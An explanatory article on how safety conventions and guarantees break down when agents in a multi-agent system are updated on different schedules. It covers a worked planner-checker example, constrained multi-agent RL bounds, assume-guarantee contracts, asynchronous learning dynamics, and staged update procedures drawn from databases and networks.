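# Safety when agents in a team are updated on different schedules

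## What changes when one agent is updated and its partners are not

A multi-agent system is a set of artificial agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. An agent observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes again. A warehouse robot is an agent, and so is a large language model wrapped in software that lets it use tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes language-model agents as repeatedly planning, acting and observing. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained model, it uses to choose what to do in each situation. A team's joint policy is the set of all its agents' policies.

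When a developer retrains or replaces one agent and leaves the others as they were, the unchanged agents become frozen partners in a mixed-version team. The team's joint policy changes even though most of its agents do not. Safety precautions that worked in the old team can fail in the mixed one, even when the new agent does better than the old one on every test it takes alone.

### Conventions, and the ones that prevent harm

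Two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. They pass if both keep right or both keep left, and collide if one keeps right and the other left. *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2018) presents the same problem for two drivers as a game called Choosing Sides, in which each driver scores 10 if both choose the same side, whichever side it is, and 0 if they don't. A convention is a way of acting that works because the others follow it too, though another way would have worked as well.

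The classic definition comes from the philosopher David Lewis. As Mellema et al. (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, restate it, a pattern of behaviour is a convention if it is common knowledge that everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do. That suits people. It is less clear that a trained robot expects or prefers anything, so some researchers on learning agents use a definition that looks only at results. For Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, a convention is a set of policies that do well when paired with each other. In an earlier version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues make this exact. Write J(π, π′) for the average score of a team in which one agent follows policy π and the other follows π′. Two policies in the same convention satisfy

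J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

and two policies from different conventions satisfy

J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ

where ε is a small allowance and δ is a larger one. In words, a pair that shares a convention does about as well as the worse of the two matched pairs, and a pair that doesn't share one does clearly worse than either. Two conventions can have identical scores among their own followers and still fail together. A fleet of right-keeping robots and a fleet of left-keeping robots may both have spotless records, and those records give no warning of what happens when a robot moves from one building to the other.

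A safety convention is a convention whose breakdown causes harm. The corridor rule is one if the robots are heavy enough to hurt someone. Another example is closer to how people now use language models. A planner breaks a job into tasks and marks the risky ones, and a checker reviews the marked tasks. Almost any mark would work, as long as both agents use the same one.

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) lists conventions imposed by a system's designer as one way to coordinate agents, alongside communication and learning. An imposed convention is probably documented somewhere. But if agents settled on a convention during training, there may be no record of it, and a developer who retrains one of them may not know there was anything to preserve.

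### Why the schedules differ

Often nobody can update every agent at once, which would be the simplest fix, because the agents have separate owners. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In the second kind, each organisation controls only its own agents and cannot inspect the others. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) likewise assumes a pool that changes as independent developers add, improve or retire their systems. It simulates such a change by removing ten agents that receive no work and adding twelve stronger ones. The agent that assigns the work then learns a new policy, whereas a frozen partner would not.

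Cost also puts agents on different update schedules, even when they share one owner. Retraining and retesting an agent takes money and time, so a team that can afford only one upgrade will look for the agent whose upgrade would help most. *IF-MAP* (2026) offers a method for choosing that agent. Across five replacement models, upgrading the agent it selected brought 1.86 to 2.05 times the gain of upgrading one chosen at random. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, and it deliberately creates a mixed-version team. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls replacing one component while holding the others fixed "the most common case in practice".

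An agent can change without its owner deciding to update it. Many agents run on a language model that a provider hosts, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers may update a hosted model without changing the address at which customers reach it. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents at 12 organisations and surveyed 80 more. They named the "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which an agent's planning and tool use can shift even though its developers have not touched the code, prompts or tools. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that ordinary change control tends to miss this because the provider's release is not a change event inside the customer's organisation. A customer can sometimes avoid the surprise by pinning the model, which means fixing its version so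 that it does not change without notice. If the customer pins one agent's model but not another's, the team can still end up with a mix of updated and older agents.

Engineers often stagger a release so that a fault reaches a few machines before it reaches all of them. During this kind of rolling upgrade, old and new versions run side by side. Engineers call this version skew, and it has caused failures in ordinary software since long before language models.

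Perhaps this affects few elaborate teams of agents today. In consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a task.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A planner handles 1,000 tasks a day, of which 20 are dangerous. It flags 19 of these (95%), and the checker stops 99% of those 19. The one dangerous task that the planner misses gets through, and the checker lets through another 0.19 on average, for a total of about 1.2 a day.

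The developer now installs a better planner, which flags 99% of the dangerous tasks, or 19.8 of the 20, cutting the planner's own misses from 1 a day to 0.2. But the new planner words its flags differently, and the unchanged checker recognises only 70% of them, or 13.86. The checker stops 99% of these, or 13.72. About 6.3 dangerous tasks now get through each day, more than five times as many as before the upgrade.

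If the developer also updates the checker to recognise every flag, the 0.2 unflagged tasks and 1% of the 19.8 flagged ones get through. That makes about 0.4 a day, the best result so far.

In the remaining pairing, the old planner with the new checker, the number of tasks that get through depends on how many of the old flags the new checker recognises. If it recognises all of them, about 1.2 tasks get through, and the developer could have updated the checker first at no extra risk. If it recognises only 70%, about 6.8 get through. The difference comes from backward compatibility, the degree to which an updated agent keeps the behaviour its partners relied on.

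| Planner | Checker | Dangerous tasks getting through per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 1.2 |
| New | Old | 6.3 |
| Old | New | 1.2 if the checker recognises all old flags, 6.8 if it recognises 70% |
| New | New | 0.4 |

The four-way comparison measures the harm from all four pairings of old and new planners and checkers. The harm due to the mix is the mixed team's harm minus that of the worse matched team. The old planner and old checker let through 1.2 dangerous tasks a day, and the new planner and new checker let through 0.4. The new planner and old checker let through about 5.1 more a day than the old team. If the checker's update arrives 30 days after the planner's, the mixed team lets through about 150 more dangerous tasks in that time than the old team would have.

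Using the worse matched team as the baseline follows the logic of the inequalities of Sriraman and colleagues, reversed because higher scores are better and higher harm is worse. This baseline separates the effect of a mismatch from a drop in quality. Suppose the new planner and new checker together let 8 tasks through. The mixed team's 6.3 would then lie between the figures for the two matched teams, so the harm due to the mix would be negative and the rise would be attributed to the new versions themselves. Someone deciding whether to install the planner should still look at the rise over the old team, because the added harm is real whatever its cause.

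### Why testing each agent alone misses it

Before release, the developer tests each agent separately. The planner's test measures the share of dangerous tasks it flags, and the score rises from 95% to 99%. The checker's test uses a file of tasks flagged in the old wording, and the score stays at 99%. Both results are correct, but neither test shows that the old checker recognises only 70% of the new planner's flags, because that figure depends on both agents. The new planner improves on the old one only if the old checker recognises at least 96% of its flags.

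Even when testing the whole team, a developer can miss the problem if the test reports only an overall success rate. Five more failures among 1,000 tasks would lower that rate from 99.9% to 99.4%, which the developer could easily mistake for noise.

Real systems have the same weak point. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) describes teams in which an agent's output contains both an answer for other agents and markers for the program that directs the work. Rewriting the agent's instructions can improve the answer but damage the markers, so the program may send a message to the wrong agent or crash. A crash is arguably preferable because somebody notices it, whereas the unrecognised flag in the invented example raises no alarm. Even an agreed format may not help across organisations, because, as Reid and colleagues note, a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things on each side.

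*MDIA* (2026) reports a milder case in a medical pipeline. Putting a newer Gemini model in the reasoning role lowered the pipeline's score by 1.65 percentage points. After the developers corrected how the pipeline passed on multi-turn conversations, the same swap produced a net gain. This is a quality score from one system, so it is little evidence about harm, but it shows that a better model can lower a pipeline's performance until the rest of the pipeline is adjusted.

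These cases reflect a general result. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group. The result does not establish how often this happens, but the practical advice is the same either way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers test for behaviour that emerges between agents even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation.

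Testing the team together isn't enough, because a joint test can show that the team fails without showing why. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in teams of language-model agents, finds that evaluations often show a failure without isolating what the interaction between agents contributed to it, and it calls for matched comparisons. The four-way comparison is a matched comparison for updates.

### Terms from neighbouring research

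Researchers who train cooperating agents have long run a larger form of the four-way comparison. They test agents with the partners they trained with, which is called self-play, and with other partners, which is called cross-play. Sriraman and colleagues tabulate the score of every policy paired with every other and look for clusters of policies that score well together. In their tasks the two agents have the same job, so it makes no difference which agent follows which policy. But a planner and a checker have different jobs, so a tester has to measure both the new planner with the old checker and the old planner with the new checker.

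Non-stationarity means that an agent's surroundings change when the other agents change their policies. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) also calls this the moving target problem. It can hurt an agent that has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent's expected score can shift because others updated, even when its own policy and the task stay fixed. The old checker, for example, went from stopping 94% of all dangerous tasks to stopping 69%, though it had not changed. Much of the research on this problem concerns agents that keep learning and can adapt as their partners change, which a frozen agent cannot do.

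Two other problems have similar names. The first arises when agents act at different moments, or at the same moment without coordination. *Position* (2026) discusses coding agents that share files, where one agent's edit can silently overwrite another's. This can happen even between identical copies of one agent. Taking turns would prevent it, but does not help the planner and checker, which already take turns. The second problem arises in some training systems, which collect experience with a slightly older copy of the policy they are improving, so the learner works from outdated data. Fresh data removes that mismatch, whereas the mismatch between different agents at work in a mixed-version team lasts until somebody updates the partner or restores the old behaviour.

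The last term, KL divergence, is a number for how far a new policy's choices depart from the old policy's. In a given situation it is

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(a) · log( new(a) / old(a) )

where the sum runs over the possible actions a, and new(a) and old(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. It is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows large when the new policy favours actions that the old one almost never took. Developers can use it to keep an update close to what partners are used to. *When Cooperation Must Change* (2026), for instance, presents a method for making a team give up an unwanted convention. Agents may drop the old convention and then fail to agree on another, so the method starts from the old joint policy's probabilities, raises those of useful alternatives and lowers those of actions likely to complete the unwanted pattern.

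Any formal limit on how much an update can raise a partner's safety costs needs a measure of the distance between the old and new policies, but averaging that distance over all tasks can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose the old and new planners behave identically on the 980 harmless tasks and differ only in how they flag the 20 dangerous ones. The KL divergence averaged over the day's 1,000 tasks is then one fiftieth of its average on the dangerous tasks, which are the only ones where the checker depends on the planner's wording.

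## What can be proved about one agent's update and its partners' safety

A developer who cannot test every mixed team would like a guarantee that if the new agent stays close enough to the old one, its partners will stay within their safety limits. Such guarantees exist, but they are weak, and the best-known one contains an error that matters most for frozen partners.

### Safety costs and their limits

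*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) models a team as a constrained Markov game. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and the current state and the agents' actions together determine how likely each next state is. The agents share one reward. Each agent also has its own safety costs, which depend on the state and that agent's action, and each cost has a limit.

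The limit applies to the expected discounted total cost, written J. Discounting multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Because J is an average over possible runs, a team can respect its limit and still occasionally have a disastrous run. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists stricter limits, such as one that must hold at every step, but most of the theory concerns averages.

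In an invented warehouse with two robots, a loader receives a penalty of 1 for every step at which its exit is blocked. The carrier alone determines whether the exit will be blocked at the next step, by where it puts its crates. The exit starts clear. If the carrier blocks it with probability p each time and the discount factor is 0.9, the loader's expected total penalty is 0.9p + 0.81p + ... = 9p. The old carrier blocks the exit 1% of the time, so the loader's total is 0.09. A new, faster carrier blocks it 2% of the time, which raises the total to 0.18. If the loader's limit is 0.1, its total now exceeds the limit, even though its own policy has not changed.

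### The best-known bound, and its error

The bound compares actions by their cost advantage. An action's cost advantage in a given state is the expected total cost if the agent takes that action now and then follows its usual policy, minus the expected total cost if it follows that policy from the start. A positive number means the action does more harm than usual.

Lemma 4.3 of Gu and colleagues limits what an agent's cost can become after some or all of the team's policies have changed. For agent i,

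J_i(new) ≤ J_i(old) + L_i + ν · (sum of all agents' KL changes)

ν = 4γ · max|A_i| / (1 − γ)²

Here max|A_i| is the largest size of agent i's cost advantage. L_i is the surrogate term, which estimates the effect of agent i's own new choices by applying them in the states that the old team used to visit. The new team may visit different states, and the last term allows for that. An agent's KL change is the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state, so a big change on a few dangerous tasks cannot disappear into an average. (The lemma puts the old policy first in the divergence, the reverse of the order given earlier, but the proof works either way.)

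A frozen partner's policy does not change, so its surrogate term is zero. Under the lemma, any rise in its cost must therefore come from the KL changes of the other agents. Suppose γ = 0.9 and no advantage is larger than 1. Then ν = 4 × 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 = 360. If one other agent updates with a KL change of 0.001, the frozen partner's cost should rise by at most 0.36.

The lemma is false as printed. Its A_i measures only the effect of agent i's own action, averaged over what the others usually do. In the warehouse, nothing the loader does affects its cost, so its advantage is always zero and ν is zero too. The lemma then implies that the loader's cost cannot rise, yet it doubles. The standard proof needs the advantage of the team's joint action, but the paper's proof substitutes the advantage of one agent's action. Gu and colleagues describe the missing effect in a footnote, where a car that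 crosses on red creates traffic that later endangers other cars.

The paper's main safety theorem rests on this lemma. Its algorithm updates the agents one after another in random order and computes how far each may move before it could push another agent over a limit. The theorem states that every joint policy along the way respects every limit. But in the warehouse, the loader's ν is zero, so the formula puts no cap on the carrier's change to protect the loader. The other half of the theorem, that the team's reward never falls, uses joint-action advantages and does not have this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* repeats the faulty inequality in its own sketch of the proof.

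### A bound that covers frozen partners

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, give a version for costs that depend on everyone's actions. It has the same shape, but A is now the advantage of the joint action, and the surrogate uses the updated agent's new choices together with the others' old ones. When only one agent changes, this version is sound. It also covers a cost that only a frozen partner pays, since such a cost is a special case of one that could depend on everybody:

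rise in the partner's cost ≤ L(the updated agent's new choices) + ν · (the updated agent's KL change)

If two agents change at once, a developer needs the surrogate for the pair, because the lemma as stated counts only one agent's new choices and would leave out the direct effect of the other's.

So the surrogate for a frozen partner is generally not zero, and it must be added to the 0.36. A KL change of 0.001 can move at most about 2.2 percentage points of probability from some actions to others. With advantages no larger than 1, that shifts the expected cost by at most about 0.045 per step, or 0.45 over the discounted future. The frozen partner's cost can therefore rise by at most about 0.36 + 0.45 = 0.81.

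This worst-case bound is loose. In the warehouse, the surrogate is 0.09, which happens to equal the true rise, but the penalty term adds about 1.0, making the bound about twelve times the true rise. Part of the slack is easy to remove with the single-agent bound that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* takes from earlier work, because that bound also holds for a team if "action" means the joint action. It cuts the penalty in the earlier example from 0.36 to 0.18, and the total from 0.81 to 0.63.

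Even so, such bounds can certify only tiny updates. A KL change of 0.001 is roughly equivalent to an agent going from keeping right 50% of the time to 52.2% of the time. If a frozen partner is only 0.2 below its limit and the developer knows nothing about the surrogate, the KL change has to stay below about 0.00012.

Replacing a model is a much larger change. In the earlier example, the old checker often fails to recognise the new planner's flags. Suppose that 30% of those flags use a wording that the old planner used once in a thousand. The KL change is then about 0.35, and the penalty term alone is about 126. The total cost cannot exceed 10 if each step costs at most 1, so the bound cannot show whether an update of this size is safe or dangerous.

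However far the update moves the agent's policy, the cost cannot rise if the agent's new choices have an average cost advantage of zero or less in every state, given what its frozen partners do. This is because the exact change in cost equals the discounted sum, along the new team's path, of the old team's advantages for the actions now taken. A carrier that stops blocking the exit meets this condition however large its KL change. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, use the same reasoning to protect a team's reward while its agents explore. They find it intractable to enforce the condition in every state, so they train on an approximation from sampled runs, and they assume that all agents update in step. For safety costs, relying on samples is probably a bigger problem than that assumption, because the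 states that matter most may hardly appear in the old team's records.

### From the theorem to working software

Practical algorithms give up more of the guarantee. Gu and colleagues' MACPO replaces the largest KL divergence in any state with an average over sampled states, so a large change can again be hidden among many harmless tasks. It also replaces the cost function with a straight-line approximation. The resulting policy can break a limit, in which case the algorithm takes a step that lowers the cost. Du, Gou and Cai (2025) add, in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, that the guarantee assumes known value functions, meaning the true expected totals from each state, while real agents have only estimates. They also say it does not account for agents that see only part of their surroundings, as real agents do.

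The algorithms still did well in simulation. Gu and colleagues trained agents that each controlled some of the body parts of one robot, with a cost for coming too close to a wall or, in some tasks, falling over. Across five random seeds, their two methods brought costs to zero or nearly zero, while three methods that did not enforce the safety limits largely violated them. On every task, the most successful of those three earned at least as much reward as either safe method. All of the agents in these experiments learned together, with none held fixed, so the results are evidence about training a team from scratch.

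The safety guarantee needed also depends on where the new agent learns. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* separates methods that keep an agent safe throughout learning from the larger number that guarantee safety only for the finished policy. The weaker guarantee may be enough if the developer trains the agent in a simulator and installs only the result. If the agent keeps learning after it is installed, its frozen partners are exposed to every intermediate policy, which the weaker guarantee doesn't cover.

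### Limits that agents share

A collision involves at least two agents, so attributing its cost to one of them can be arbitrary. Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety in a cooperating team is a property of the team, and compare training with a separate cost limit for each agent to training with one joint limit. Separate limits are easier to scale because each agent's cost estimate uses local information and doesn't grow with the team. Joint limits usually allow better estimates but become unwieldy in large teams. The researchers' own method, which rewards agents for seeing unfamiliar situations, cut unsafe behaviour by up to 50% compared with the usual baselines, with equal or better task scores.

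A developer can split a shared limit among the agents if the team's cost is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. Each agent can then keep its own term within its part of the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* points out that collision avoidance doesn't split this way, because whether an agent's position is dangerous depends on where the other agents are.

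Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, work on what to do then. Their example has three robots carrying one payload towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive equal blame for the near-collision, they make conflicting corrections and get stuck. The method instead measures how strongly each robot's action affects the payload's safety margin, by tracing the effect through a model of the physics, and divides the blame in proportion:

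agent i's share = z_i / (z_1 + ... + z_n)

where z_i is the size of agent i's effect. The shares add up to 1, so the team's total cost stays the same. Compared with other constrained methods, the rate of runs that were both safe and successful was 1.6 to 5.1 times as high in payload transport and 11.1% higher in a navigation task. In a traffic task, throughput rose by 50% to 68%.

In a mixed-version team, the agent that deserves most of the blame may be one that is no longer learning. If the robot that ought to push sideways is frozen, blaming it cannot change its behavior, so the other two have to find a way around the obstacle that does not depend on its pushing sideways. This case does not arise in the published method, because all the agents share one set of policy parameters and change together.

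### Checking what each agent relies on

The bounds above treat every change in behaviour as a possible source of harm, but a developer often knows which changes can affect a partner. For example, the checker depends on the planner's marks, but not on the order in which the planner works or how it phrases its other reports.

Computer scientists have applied assume-guarantee reasoning since the early 1980s to programs that run at the same time. Each component has a guarantee and a list of assumptions about its surroundings under which the guarantee holds. The whole system is safe if the components' guarantees together imply all of their assumptions.

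The contract might require the planner to mark at least 95% of dangerous tasks in the agreed wording, and the checker to stop 99% of the dangerous tasks that reach it with such a mark. Together these guarantees keep misses no higher than the old team's level. The new planner puts a recognisable mark on only about 69% of dangerous tasks, so it fails the contract, and the developer can learn this without running the two agents together.

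After updating the planner, the developer has to recheck whether it still meets the old guarantee and whether it now assumes more than the old planner did, for instance that the checker will send back unclear tasks with a question. The frozen checker's own proof is still valid and doesn't have to be redone, which is the method's main advantage. But the checker's guarantee holds only if the planner provides what the checker assumes, so an update to the planner can void that guarantee without any change to the checker.

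Promises that depend on each other may not guarantee safety. If each of two robots promises to keep right provided that the other does, both promises can hold while neither robot keeps right. The usual remedy is to order the promises in time, so that each robot keeps right at each step if the other has kept right at every earlier step. If both start on the right and keep these promises, neither can be the first to leave it.

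The checker's 99% also depends on the file of tasks used to measure it, and a new planner may flag different tasks. If the new planner catches harder cases that the old one missed, the checker could stop fewer than 99% of them even when every mark is legible. A guarantee about every possible marked task would still hold, but a trained checker is unlikely to have one.

The largest obstacle to a proof is that somebody has to write the assumptions down. Engineers usually document message formats, which is partly why there are proofs about ordinary software running two versions at once. When agents form their conventions in training, a new model may break an assumption that nobody has noticed.

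### When the updates happen

The discussion so far covers a single update. A team that stays in service goes through many, and the order of those updates can determine whether its agents ever agree.

Suppose the two corridor robots start with mismatched rules, and each works out its best response to the other's current rule. If both change at the same moment, they swap sides and collide again. They can keep swapping forever, each time making a choice that would have been right if the other had not changed. If one changes while the other waits, their rules match after a single change and neither has a reason to change again. Staggered updates can therefore sometimes help, because the robot being updated responds to a partner whose rule stays fixed.

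Agents with no common schedule can get much the same effect through random inertia, where an agent that would do better to change keeps its old choice with some probability λ. The mismatched robots then agree in the next round if exactly one of them changes its choice, which has probability 2λ(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, this probability is one half, and the chance that they are still mismatched after ten rounds is less than one in a thousand.

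*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) builds a general result on this idea. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run cost of each action in each state. In this version, the agent holds its policy fixed for a phase, apart from occasional random experiments, while it updates its estimates. At the end of the phase, it keeps its policy if the estimates show it to be close to the best. Otherwise, it keeps the policy with probability λ and picks at random among the near-best policies the rest of the time. Each agent can end its phases on its own schedule, whereas earlier algorithms of this type needed all agents to end their phases together.

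Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, unsynchronised learners in weakly acyclic games reach equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to 1. At an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any starting combination of fixed policies, some sequence of best responses, made by one agent at a time, ends in an equilibrium. Teams whose members share a single cost function are an important case.

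One of those settings is a constant learning rate, which fixes how much weight each new observation gets. Many learning algorithms lower the rate over time so that the estimates settle down. That works when the partner stays the same, but it makes an agent slow to notice that a partner has changed. In a plain average of 10,000 observations made with the old partner and 1,000 made with the new one, the new partner accounts for only 9%. With a constant rate of 0.01, the same 1,000 observations reduce the weight of everything before the change to less than one part in 20,000. However, a constant rate also means the estimates never stop fluctuating, so agents have to tolerate choices that look slightly worse than the best.

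The theorem does not cover a permanently frozen partner, because it requires that no agent's phases be too many times longer than another's. This hardly matters for a team of two, since when one agent never changes, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and standard Q-learning can find its best response. But the new agent has to learn with that particular partner, because an agent trained elsewhere and then installed has learned its best response to a different partner.

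### Agents that learn at different speeds

In cases between equal schedules and a frozen partner, some agents learn faster than others. Researchers sometimes arrange this on purpose. Yongacoglu and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work that a fast learner can treat a slow one as fixed, which simplifies the mathematics and often makes learning more stable. One such method, for two-player zero-sum games, has a performance guarantee for only one of the players.

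Unequal speeds can also do damage. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games*, study agents that each adjust a number in small steps to lower their own cost. In one example three agents follow these rules, where η is a small step size:

x₁ ← x₁ − η(0.1x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)

x₂ ← x₂ − η(−2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 4x₃)

x₃ ← x₃ − η(−3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.7x₃)

If all three agents update equally often, the numbers settle at zero, the equilibrium. If the first agent updates twice as often as the others and nothing else changes, including each agent's update rule, the numbers grow without limit.

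Under the same rules, freezing one agent can make the other two unstable. If x₃ is held at zero and the other two start at 1, x₁ rises by 1.9η and x₂ by 1.8η at the next step, and both keep growing because each pushes the other up. The third agent's reactions had kept the pair stable. Freezing the first or second agent instead leaves the remaining two stable, so a developer could not tell from the number of frozen agents whether the team will remain stable.

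Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules out such trouble for any schedule in which every agent updates at least once in every B steps. Roughly, each agent's own choice must affect its incentives more than all the other agents' choices combined, after suitable weighting. Their limit on the remaining error grows with about the cube of B, so doubling B makes the limit about eight times as large. Conventions are close to the opposite of what the condition requires, because the best side of a corridor for a robot to take depends entirely on which side its partner takes.

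### Equilibrium is not safety

A proof that agents reach equilibrium doesn't limit how much harm they do on the way. If the two mismatched robots learn in phases of 10,000 meetings that happen to end together, with λ = 0.5, they need two phases on average to match, and they collide nearly 20,000 times before they do. Shorter phases would reduce the number of collisions, but the proof of convergence relies on phases long enough for accurate estimates. Collisions also continue at equilibrium, because the algorithm never stops experimenting. If each robot picks a side at random in 2% of meetings, about 200 of every 10,000 meetings end in a collision.

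The equilibrium itself may be bad. Suppose that writing marks takes the planner a little effort and reading them takes the checker a little. If the planner writes no marks and the checker never looks for them, neither can do better by changing alone, because a mark helps only if it is both written and read. Every dangerous task then goes through.

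## Procedures proved safe while two versions run together

Engineers have proved that some databases and networks stay correct while old and new versions run side by side. Each proof depends on following a particular update procedure and on having a written description of what every version does. Nobody has such a description of a trained planner or checker, but a developer can still use the procedures.

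### Changing a database in small steps

*Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google changes the layout of F1, the database behind its AdWords advertising business. Hundreds of servers work on one shared store of data, and each keeps its own copy of the schema, which lists the store's tables and their indexes. An index is a separate list that helps a server find rows quickly, for instance by phone number. Google could not take the database offline for a change, and it could not switch all the servers at once because it had no reliable list of which ones were running at any moment.

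Suppose a new schema adds an index. A server with the new schema inserts a row and adds a matching entry to the index. A server with the old schema then deletes the row but leaves the entry, because its schema doesn't include the index. A search that reads only the index will return data from the deleted row. Both servers followed their own schema correctly, and the damage remains after the last server has updated.

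Google avoids this by taking the index through two intermediate states. While the index is delete-only, servers remove its entries where necessary but never create or read them. While it is write-only, servers create entries as well but still don't read them. The full sequence is

absent → delete-only → write-only → fill in missing entries → public

where "public" means that servers use the index normally. When some servers treat the index as absent and others as delete-only, no server creates entries, so none can be left behind. When some treat it as delete-only and others as write-only, some servers create entries but all of them remove entries. A background program then adds the entries that are still missing. After that, both write-only and public servers keep the index complete, so it is safe for the public ones to read it.

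Skipping a state brings the trouble back. If one server treats the index as write-only while another treats it as absent, the second can again delete a row and leave its entry. If one treats it as public while another treats it as delete-only, rows inserted by the second will be missing from an index that the first already searches. The developers of another distributed database, CockroachDB (2015), adopted the same states and rule out that second jump. (Rae and colleagues do allow it for a column that rows may leave empty, since nothing is wrong if the value is missing.)

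The proofs cover only neighbouring states, so servers may use at most two schema versions at a time, the latest and the one before it. Google enforces this with leases, which let a server use a schema for a few minutes. A server that cannot renew its lease shuts down, and the store rejects any write based on an expired lease. Administrators issue at most one new schema per lease period. A change that doesn't require backfilling data takes 10 to 20 minutes. Rae and colleagues say they could have allowed more than two versions, but this would have made it much harder to reason about correctness.

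They consider a change safe if any operation, under either schema, leaves the data valid under both. The old schema needs protection even though it will soon be gone, because an old server working on data that its schema does not describe can do lasting damage, as in the example of the deleted row. The test treats the two schemas alike, so a step that is safe in one direction is safe in the other, and Google removes an index by going through the same states in reverse.

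The procedure worked in service but slowed operations moderately. Over about ten weeks, Google made 19 schema changes, during which users carried out more than 50 million operations. While a change was under way, the median write time rose from 107 to 179 milliseconds and the median query time rose by 3.5%. Writing out the formal model also exposed two subtle bugs in the system already running.

### Updating the planner and checker in three steps

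In the invented example of the planner and checker, installing the new planner first raised the number of dangerous tasks that got through from 1.2 to 6.3 a day. The F1 procedure suggests updating the checker first, because it makes every server able to remove an index entry before any server creates one. The developer can teach the checker to recognise both flag wordings, then switch the planner, and then drop the old wording.

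| Stage | Planner | Flags the checker recognises | Dangerous tasks getting through per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Old | All old, 70% of new | 1.2 |
| Checker learns both wordings | Old | All old, all new | 1.2 |
| Planner switches | New | All old, all new | 0.4 |
| Checker drops the old wording | New | All new | 0.4 |

The team goes straight from the old matched team's figure to the new one's, and no stage is worse than the start.

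Taking the last step too early can be dangerous. Suppose the developer runs ten copies of the planner and one is still the old version, which handles 100 tasks a day, 2 of them dangerous. If the checker no longer recognises any of the old wording, both get through. Another 0.36 dangerous tasks a day get through from the nine new copies, for a total of about 2.4, twice as many as at the start. Leases would prevent this, because an old planner that could not renew its permission to send tasks would stop without anyone having to find it.

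The three-step order does not work if another organisation owns the checker and will not change it. In that case, the new planner can write every flag in both the old and new wordings. If the old checker reads these double flags as well as it read the old ones, the number getting through falls straight to 0.4. The developer has to test this, because the extra words might make the checker less accurate. F1 has a similar stage for its locks, which stop two users from overwriting each other's changes. When Google moves a column of data from one lock to another, servers check and update both locks for a while.

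### One set of rules for each packet

Each switch in a network forwards small units of data, called packets, according to its own list of rules. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the old and new rules both enforce a security policy but a mixture of them does not. The policy blocks remote logins from guests and unknown users. At first, filter A handles both groups and blocks their logins, while filters B and C let through everything from students and staff. The operator then wants to move guests to B, which would start blocking logins, and move students to C.

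If the entry switch changes first, guests' logins reach B before it starts blocking and get through. If B changes first, it blocks students who are allowed to log in. A safe order is to move the students to C, wait for their last packets to clear B, make B block logins, and then move the guests. Finding such an order takes careful work even in a network this small, and sometimes none exists. For example, if A and C are to swap roles, no sequence of single changes is safe throughout.

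The more general solution is per-packet consistency, which means that each packet follows either the old rules all the way or the new rules all the way. Changing every switch at the same instant would not achieve it, because some packets would be halfway through the network at the time. Reitblatt and colleagues use a two-phase method in which the entry switches stamp every packet with a version number:

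1. The operator installs the new rules on the interior switches, to be used only for packets stamped with the new number. No packet has that number yet, so nothing changes.
2. The entry switches start stamping packets with the new number. Packets already in the network finish under the old rules, which the operator then deletes.

Reitblatt and colleagues prove that any property of a single packet's path that holds under both the old and new rules also holds throughout a per-packet consistent update. The operator doesn't have to specify which properties matter. Conversely, any update that preserves all such properties must be per-packet consistent.

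The drawback is that switches hold both sets of rules at once. In simulated networks of 48 switches, the worst-affected switch needed 80% to 100% more rules than usual. A refinement that replaces only the affected paths cut the number of rule installations to between 39% and 59% of the full method's in routing tests, but it saved little or nothing in some tests where almost every path changed. Sukapuram and Barua (2015) point out in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* that the method also does not specify how to detect when the last old packet has left and the old rules can be deleted.

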